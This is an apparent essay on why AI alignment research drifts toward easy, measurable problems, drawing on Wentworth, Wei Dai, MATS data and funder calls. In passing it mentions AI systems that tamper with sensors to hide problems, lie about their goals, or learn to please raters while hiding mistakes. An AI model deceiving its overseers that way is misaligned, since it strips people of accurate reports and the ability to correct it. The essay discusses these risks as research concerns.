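Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, such as that a thief has fooled a security camera. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He produces some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't made progress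 on anything likely to be a bottleneck.

In Wentworth's model, a field can fill up with people working on easy problems even if nobody prefers them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year 60% of the first group and 20% of the second give up. After three years, about 6 people are still working on hard problems and 51 on easy ones. The result would be the same whether the hard problems were ten times as valuable as the easy ones or worthless. Wentworth concedes that under his model it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on".

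He thinks selection explains only part of the pattern, so he adds a psychological explanation he calls "flinching away". Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI that tampers with its sensors could hide a problem completely, leaving researchers with nothing to learn from. She wonders whether they could do without accurate sensors, but within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she might justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version still helps a little, or that her work will make near-term AIs safe enough to solve the rest.

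Carol's last justification is close to Carlsmith's detailed argument that researchers should first build AIs that can help with the harder questions. That argument could be right even though it may be convenient for people who want to work on easy problems. Wentworth says the details of the justifications don't matter much, because someone who loses one will promptly find another. His explanation is hard to test, because he could say the same about any reason a researcher gives for working on an easy problem.

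Wentworth also describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to build AGI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is too difficult for racing to be an option, while the other's views leave some room for it. The executive sides with the second adviser. This could happen even if both advisers' research were equally easy to measure, so the worry is separate from measurability bias. It could still push a company's research in the same direction.

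Alice wants an AI to tell people the truth, and Bob wants people to be able to judge what an AI tells them. Neither is working on what an AI should value. Wentworth's complaint is about easy and hard problems, and many of the hard ones concern how to get an AI to do what people mean when they can't check its work. So someone could agree with everything he says about Bob and still think questions about values should wait.

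### The reply that experiments rescued the field

A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* takes nearly the opposite view, calling the older theoretical work "a castle in the clouds". The commenter thinks the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Early arguments about the danger of AI relied on loose analogies, especially with evolution, and on simplifying assumptions, such as that an AI has unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between its own reasoning and the outside world. Neural networks turned out to be different. Even when the theory was correct, the commenter argues, nobody had a way to put it into practice.

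On this account, the field had a bias toward theory. Speculating about ideal reasoners is fun and running experiments is tedious, so theory attracted newcomers and kept them. People who had first taken AI risk seriously because of theoretical arguments were also reluctant to conclude that they had wasted their time. Aschenbrenner made a similar complaint in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, where he praised Christiano's earlier ideas but doubted that his newer, heavily mathematical research would lead anywhere.

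Defenders of theory answered that idealized assumptions are normal in science. Machine learning researchers themselves assume unlimited resources when they prove that a neural network can approximate almost any function. The theorists were also the people who had studied what happens when an AI is part of the world it reasons about. One defender asked the critics for their own predictions about superintelligent systems and expected them to rely on the same analogies, because nobody has anything better. The challenge is fair, but if it succeeds, it shows that both sides are guessing about superintelligence, which is no reason to prefer theory.

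Another commenter thought that persisting with doomed ideas had probably been as large a problem for alignment researchers as working on whatever was easiest to study. Theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Christiano, for example, published a list of 27 points on which he differed from Yudkowsky. If experts disagree this much, most of them must be wrong about something important, and those who refuse to change course may spend years on an irrelevant problem. This makes Alice's decision to stop look wiser, since a field that praised only persistence would have kept her on a problem where she was making no progress.

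Wentworth's verdict on Alice and Bob also drew criticism from a commenter who called it massively overconfident. The commenter argued that the theoretical objections show how methods such as debate could fail in the worst case, but nobody has proved that these methods can't work in practice, perhaps as part of a patchwork. People who abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle may conclude that trial and error doesn't work when they have hardly tried it.

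A parody in the same discussion featured a former physicist who dismisses other people's research to excuse the lack of experiments in his own. The joke was unkind, but it exposes a weakness in explaining research choices by motives such as flinching. Anyone can invent a flattering or unflattering motive for any choice of problem, so these explanations can't show which problems deserve more researchers.

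The absence of feedback can also distort a field. One commenter borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's distinction between trying to be right in the end and trying to agree with whatever is popular now. People have more reason to try to be right when results come quickly and matter to their careers. When results are distant or never arrive, they can do better by supporting popular ideas. Moving people from narrow to ambitious research might then replace a bias toward visible results with one toward popular ideas.

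### When explorers can't recognize what they find

In the streetlight model, everyone learns a project's value as soon as someone has tried it. According to Premise 3, this does not happen in ambitious research. If a philosopher proposes a way to specify human values, nobody finds out at the end of the year whether the proposal was worth 0 or 10.

To reflect this in the model, suppose that the five researchers still know that one project is worth 5, but nobody can tell what any other project is worth even after trying it. One explorer still lowers the group's total by an average of 2 in the first round, but now there is no discovery to copy in the second, so the total falls from 50 to 48. A group that starts with no information also does much worse than before. Its members average 3 each per round, or 6 over both rounds, compared with 10 in a group that knows about the decent project. Under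 these assumptions, researchers are right to stay with the project whose value they know.

In practice, researchers may have some chance, q, of recognizing a great discovery if they make one. An explorer has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10, and recognizing it would let each member of the group gain 5 more in the second round. In a group of n people, the average benefit of one explorer is therefore n × 0.2 × 5 × q, or nq, and the loss is 2. Exploring is worthwhile for the group if q is greater than 2/n.

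The threshold for q falls from 40% with five researchers to 0.2% with 1,000 researchers who could all use the discovery. The streetlight objection therefore fails if nobody could ever recognize success, which is the strong version of premise 3. If success is merely hard to recognize, which is the weaker version, a large field still has good reason to send a few people to look for the discovery. It doesn't have good reason to send most of its researchers, because each additional explorer is more likely to duplicate a discovery that someone else would have made.

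This conclusion depends on the assumption that an unexplored project has a 20% chance of being twice as good as the known one, and no one has measured anything like that for research on values. If the chance were one in a million, a field of 1,000 people would do better to keep working on the known project.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the true value of the visible project, but Wentworth and his critics disagree about that value. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that the streetlight effect could be stronger when the information is biased. If a popular kind of narrow research appears to be worth 5 but is worth 1, each person who settles for it gets 2 over the two rounds instead of the 10 they expected, and they may not notice. Better tests of narrow methods would therefore help people decide whether to explore, and would also improve the methods.

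### Telling bias from sound judgment

Few people may work on ambitious alignment problems because researchers favor problems where progress is easy to measure, or because they have correctly judged that the ambitious ones are hopeless for now. Counting how many people work on each problem can't show which explanation is right.

The cancer study suggests that we could get better evidence by checking whether researchers move to a problem after someone creates the first credible test for it. The Conceptual Reasoning Index and experiments with constitutions offer a few chances to do this. If many people take up a question soon after it becomes testable, the lack of a test was probably keeping them away, rather than a belief that the question was unimportant. As with the blood cancers, we would also need to compare it with similar questions that didn't get a test, because interest in the whole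 field may be growing. Even then, a shift wouldn't prove that researchers had been biased, since it is sensible to prefer a problem once feedback makes it easier to solve.

The comparison between public and private money helps with that second question. Some alignment researchers need results within months, while others have secure positions and can wait for years. If both groups choose the same problems, pressure to show results probably isn't driving the choice. If the secure researchers choose hard problems much more often, that pressure may be a cause. But people who like hard problems may also seek out secure positions, so the fairest test would be to offer long-term support by lottery to researchers with similar records, then compare what those who received it and those who didn't work on afterwards.

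We could also copy the study of genes and count how many new approaches researchers try after a method has some success. A sharp drop would show that the search had narrowed, but not that the narrowing was a mistake. In the genetic data, exploration fell even further after scientists found a major gene, when there was much less reason to keep searching. To call the drop a bias, we would need some evidence that better ideas were available, such as a neglected approach that succeeded when a few people persisted with it.

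Asking researchers directly would be easier. They could privately estimate how important each problem is and how far an extra year of work would advance it, and someone could compare their answers with what they work on. If a researcher rates a hard problem as the best use of their time but works on an easier one, something other than premise 4 explains the choice. A researcher who rates the easier problem higher might still be rationalizing, as Wentworth would say of Carol. If so, their estimates should change when their job does, for example by becoming more optimistic about hard problems after they move to a position where nobody expects quick results.

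Others could also check Wentworth's claim that people with a physicist's training can see ways to make progress on the hard problems. If he is right, a group of such people should have results after a few years that skeptical outsiders find useful, such as a method that experimenters adopt or a proof that a popular approach can't work. A lack of results by then would be weaker evidence, because the problems might need more time. But if even the people he considers best qualified had produced nothing useful after a decade, his critics could reasonably say that the field had been right to work on other problems.

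## How visible results shape funding, mentoring and careers

A researcher who decides that a neglected problem is the best use of their time still needs a salary, a supervisor and eventually a job. The people who provide these have to judge the work from outside. *Legibility* is how easily an outsider, such as a funder, mentor or executive, can see what a problem is and whether anyone is solving it.

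A problem that's easy to understand isn't always measurable. Anyone can grasp the worry that an AI might lie about its goals, but nobody can reliably measure whether it does. Conversely, Nanda's team had a precise score for how well its sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but few executives could have said what problem a better score would solve.

One half of the definition can also hold without the other. A funder may see at once why it matters what a powerful AI values, and still have no idea whether the essay they are reviewing makes any progress toward an answer.

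### A newcomer with two projects

Suppose Ruth, a mathematics graduate, is choosing between two projects. One tests a training method meant to stop a model from giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The other is about what an AI adviser should do when its advice is changing what the user values. She thinks the second matters more.

Someone looking for a map of the field may find Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which organizes about 800 links. The review tried to include early and illegible work but concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write a paper about.

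Ruth's next step might be MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Language models scored the applications. On the Empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within technical execution, mathematics counted for 7% of the total score and machine learning engineering for 17.5%. The formula multiplied the research skills score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' work. If Ruth earned 9 out of 10 for research in an unrelated branch of mathematics, it would count as 5.4.

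She could choose the Theory track instead, or both.

| Track | Applied | Reached mentors' review | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |

Mentors ranked 11% of Theory applicants and 9% of Empirical applicants, and 5% of Theory applicants and 6% of Empirical applicants received offers. These figures show no obvious bias against theorists, but people who chose both tracks are counted in both, so some of the 36 Theory applicants who received offers may have been hired to run experiments. The tracks differ much more in their number of mentors. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists more than 30 mentors and teams under Empirical and no more than eight under Theory, several of which also appear under Empirical.

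MATS says its Theory track aims at "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models". Most of the track's mentors study how agents or neural networks work. One studies when a reasoning system can justifiably trust another, and says an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Two mentors are closer to philosophy, one working on getting AI to reason well about questions with no clear right answer and the other on which AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Ruth's question about advice might interest the first of these two, but the track offers much more room for theory in general than for research on what AI should value.

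Reviewers can see only what an applicant has already produced. MATS advises applicants to build "visible evidence of your skills", such as publications, blog posts and open-source projects. This evidence is a weak guide to how people do later. In a review of several past cohorts, MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. The information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because mentors rated only people who had done well enough to get in.

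If Ruth is accepted, she will have 12 weeks. The experiment will probably give her a result by then, even if a negative one. On the other project, she might end up with a sharper question and three answers that don't work. MATS expects Theory fellows to finish with something concrete too, but it accepts a conceptual write-up and expects many fellows to keep refining their results afterward.

A mentor who talks with Ruth every week can tell whether she dropped an idea for a good reason, which a list of papers would never show. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the strongest signal in hiring was a reference from someone who had worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knew. A good reference could therefore make up for a lack of publications, if Ruth can find one of the few mentors who do theory.

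But even a mentor may not see enough in three months. Some of the organizations told Teichman that projects of this length were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Ruth's second project would require a lot of independence. Mentors' ratings also seem to reflect one overall impression. In the MATS data, a single factor explained 60% to 70% of the variation in their ratings of different qualities, so a mentor impressed by a clean experimental result may also give high marks for judgment.

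MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of applicants get one, according to MATS. After that, a funder or employer will probably look at what they have published. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 12 of the 87 people in one recent cohort had published something after about six months, compared with 26 of 42 in another cohort after about two years. Anyone who judges fellows by their publications after six months will miss many who would publish later.

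Employers mostly want people who can make quick progress on an existing research program. MATS calls these people Iterators. It calls those who create new programs Connectors, and those who manage and support other people's research Amplifiers. Teichman found a strong preference for Iterators in technical research, as did a 2024 MATS report. However, most of the technical organizations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. These are impressions from a small number of interviews, and employers may not act on their forecasts. If they do, a record of quick experiments will help Ruth less in getting a job than it would now.

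### What funders ask for

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas. It marked eight of them as favorites, nearly all experimental, such as looking for inputs that make a model misbehave and testing whether safety training can remove a flaw that researchers planted. It set a high bar for three others and suggested that applicants avoid them if they can. Two of these are conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. None of the 21 areas is about what an AI should value.

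Open Philanthropy says its list of favorites is biased toward areas its evaluators know, and it doesn't claim that these are the most important problems. The bias makes sense for a funder that has to tell good proposals from bad ones. Open Philanthropy also thinks that many current techniques will fail on superintelligent systems, and that safer ones will need fundamental research that can take decades to become useful. It lists the theory of why models generalize as they do among its ordinary areas, without the higher bar it sets for some others.

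The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and foundations. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team likely to deliver. The innovation criterion should help people with unusual ideas, since proposals have to go beyond small improvements to existing work. But the feasibility and actionability criteria favor projects that can promise a definite outcome, because applicants need a realistic timeline and "clear, tangible outputs". The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. Ruth could offer a literature review or a list of failed definitions as a milestone, but she couldn't honestly promise a good definition by March.

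According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, including some in information theory. A funder can therefore require milestones and still fund neglected subjects.

Some grants now run for longer. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers up to $5 million or more for projects of one to three years. In August 2026 MATS opened a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year, designed to let them take calculated risks. MATS says the Residency is for "foundational questions that take years, not weeks, to pay off", and it accepts people whose best work is unpublished. But applicants need a substantial body of work, a sample of it and two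 references who know its quality, so Ruth would have to succeed at something more visible first.

### Patient money and late recognition

In *Incentives and Creativity*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied what happens when a funder gives scientists more time by comparing two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review and ends support gradually if it decides not to renew. The National Institutes of Health typically funds specific projects for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure.

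The study followed 73 Hughes investigators and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but didn't have Hughes funding. It weighted the prizewinners to resemble the Hughes investigators before their appointments, then compared how each group's work changed. The Hughes investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers that ranked among the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This is what we would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

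The study can't rule out that Hughes was good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. Hughes investigators also received more money and prestige, so patience may explain only part of the results. Like the MATS Residency, Hughes chose scientists who had already shown what they could do, so the results offer little evidence about giving five years of funding to someone straight out of university.

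Even a patient funder may rely on early signs of success, and these can be misleading. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined more than 660,000 research articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if its references paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. About 11% of the articles made a new pairing. In the first three years, the most novel articles were less likely than those with no new pairing to be in the top 1% by citations, but after 15 years they were nearly 60% more likely to be. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than their later influence would suggest.

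A funder who counted citations after three years would therefore have rejected some of the work that later mattered most. But most novel work never becomes a hit. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of becoming one, a highly novel article has a chance of about 1.6%. Citations measure influence rather than correctness, so a wrong theory of value could still be highly cited. The study supports waiting longer before judging unusual work, but it doesn't help a funder choose which unusual work to support.

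### When solving a visible problem might do harm

Company leaders and policymakers also have to decide which problems are serious, and they see less of the research than a mentor does. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that this can make useful work harmful:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem that they understand looks unsolved.
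2. They may well go ahead despite unsolved problems that they don't understand or haven't noticed.
3. Solving a problem they understand therefore brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce the risk of human extinction, and may increase it. He thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

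Suppose researchers need four years to solve a visible problem and seven to solve a hidden one. Leaders deploy as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders know about. If extra effort solves the visible problem in three years, researchers lose a year of work on the hidden one before deployment. If someone instead explains the hidden problem to the leaders, the leaders wait until year seven. Working directly on the hidden problem might accomplish less, since leaders who don't see a problem have little reason to adopt its solution.

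Many readers objected to the first premise. One recalled that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if they could see that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever problems do hold up deployment. That is true, but there may be few such problems. His own examples include models that help terrorists on request or say they want humanity to die out.

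Whether solving a visible problem sooner raises or lowers risk depends heavily on how likely leaders are to delay deployment until it is solved. Suppose the solution arrives a year sooner. If leaders would have waited for it, they deploy a year earlier, which leaves a year less for work on hidden problems and adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If they would have deployed on the same date anyway, the system is safer and the risk falls by 5 points. With these invented figures, the work does harm on average only if the chance that leaders would have waited is above 5/7, or about 71%.

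One reader applied this point to Carlsmith, whose decision to work at Anthropic had prompted Dai's essay. The reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model over mediocre written principles. Without Carlsmith's help, the reader argued, the principles would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

Work on visible problems can also be a step toward solving hidden ones. Dai raises this objection himself and attributes it to Christiano. To align systems that are smarter than people, researchers may first need knowledge and skills they can only get by aligning present-day models. Dai doubts some of the details and asks whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. But the objection could apply to those too. For instance, ProgressGym's attempt to model moral change depends on training methods that other researchers developed for ordinary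 chatbots.

The reader who brought up Carlsmith also pointed out that Dai compares problems as if they were equally tractable, when the visible ones usually allow faster progress. On this view, the best time to work on a danger is shortly before AI can cause it, when researchers can reproduce it in the lab. But by then more people will be working on it, so one more person may add less.

Work on visible problems may also make hidden ones worse, whatever leaders do. One commenter worried about this more than about early deployment, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. A model that learns to please its raters may make fewer obvious mistakes while getting better at making ones they miss. Researchers can check whether a method that fixes visible failures increases failures that only experts notice.

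Dai's argument favors ambitious research less clearly than it first seems to, because legibility depends on the audience. Many narrow problems, such as a training flaw that teaches a model to hide its mistakes, are familiar to alignment researchers but obscure to executives, while anyone can understand the question of whose values an AI should follow. One reader suggested that practical safety researchers already see themselves as working on problems that companies overlook. In this reader's view, they would rather prepare solutions than spend time persuading anyone, because they expect the problems to become obvious as AI improves.

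A reader in the same discussion challenged ambitious research more directly, arguing that if people can build an AI that accepts correction, they may be able to postpone most philosophical problems until it can help with them. The reader acknowledged Dai's worry that the public or its leaders might use that control to change right answers into wrong ones. This is a good reason to think early about who will control such a system, but it doesn't show that researchers have to settle which values are right before anyone builds it.

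Dai gave no examples of hidden problems in the essay. He explained that readers would probably not understand an example or would dismiss it as unreal, and the argument would get lost. He later published a list of problems he had tried to make more visible. A skeptical reader suspected that people had neglected many such problems for good reason, and asked for one that had once seemed obscure and was now obviously important. A few clear cases would strengthen Dai's argument a good deal, because we would also expect unimportant problems to be obscure.

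### The case for asking to see something

Demanding visible results protects people as well as money. If Ruth spends six years on her question about advice and nobody can tell whether she has achieved anything, she may find it hard to get another job, and she could have spent those years on something that worked. Teichman found in interviews that experienced supervisors are scarcer than funding in some organizations. A mentor who spends years with one person on an unproductive idea has less time for everyone else.

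The value of a review depends on what it can detect. Suppose a funder could support 20 newcomers for five years each, and four of them would eventually produce something important. Without a review, the funder pays for 100 researcher-years, or 25 for each success. If the funder reviews everyone after one year and keeps seven people, it pays for 48 researcher-years.

| How the funder chooses the seven | Expected successes | Researcher-years per success |
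|---|---|---|
| No review, everyone stays | 4 | 25 |
| The review keeps three of the four | 3 | 16 |
| The review is no better than chance | 1.4 | 34 |
| The review favors quick results and keeps one of the four | 1 | 48 |

A good review saves a great deal of effort and lets 13 people try something else four years earlier. If the reviewers can't recognize good work, a review is worse than none, because the funder pays for everyone's first year and then drops most of the people who would have succeeded. The case for demanding results is therefore strongest where an expert can recognize a promising start. Many funders can do this for experiments on current models. It is less clear that anyone can do it for research on values, though the raters in the study by Cooper and colleagues largely agreed about the quality of individual arguments.

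Funders can also ask for results that suit slow work. Applicants to the MATS Residency who want to start a new research program have to say what they will test or accomplish in the first 90 days, and what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop. Ruth could answer both questions even though she can't say when she will succeed. She might promise to write down her three best accounts of when an adviser's influence is legitimate, pay critics to find cases where each one fails, and give up the approach if a year of repairs only produces a longer list of exceptions.
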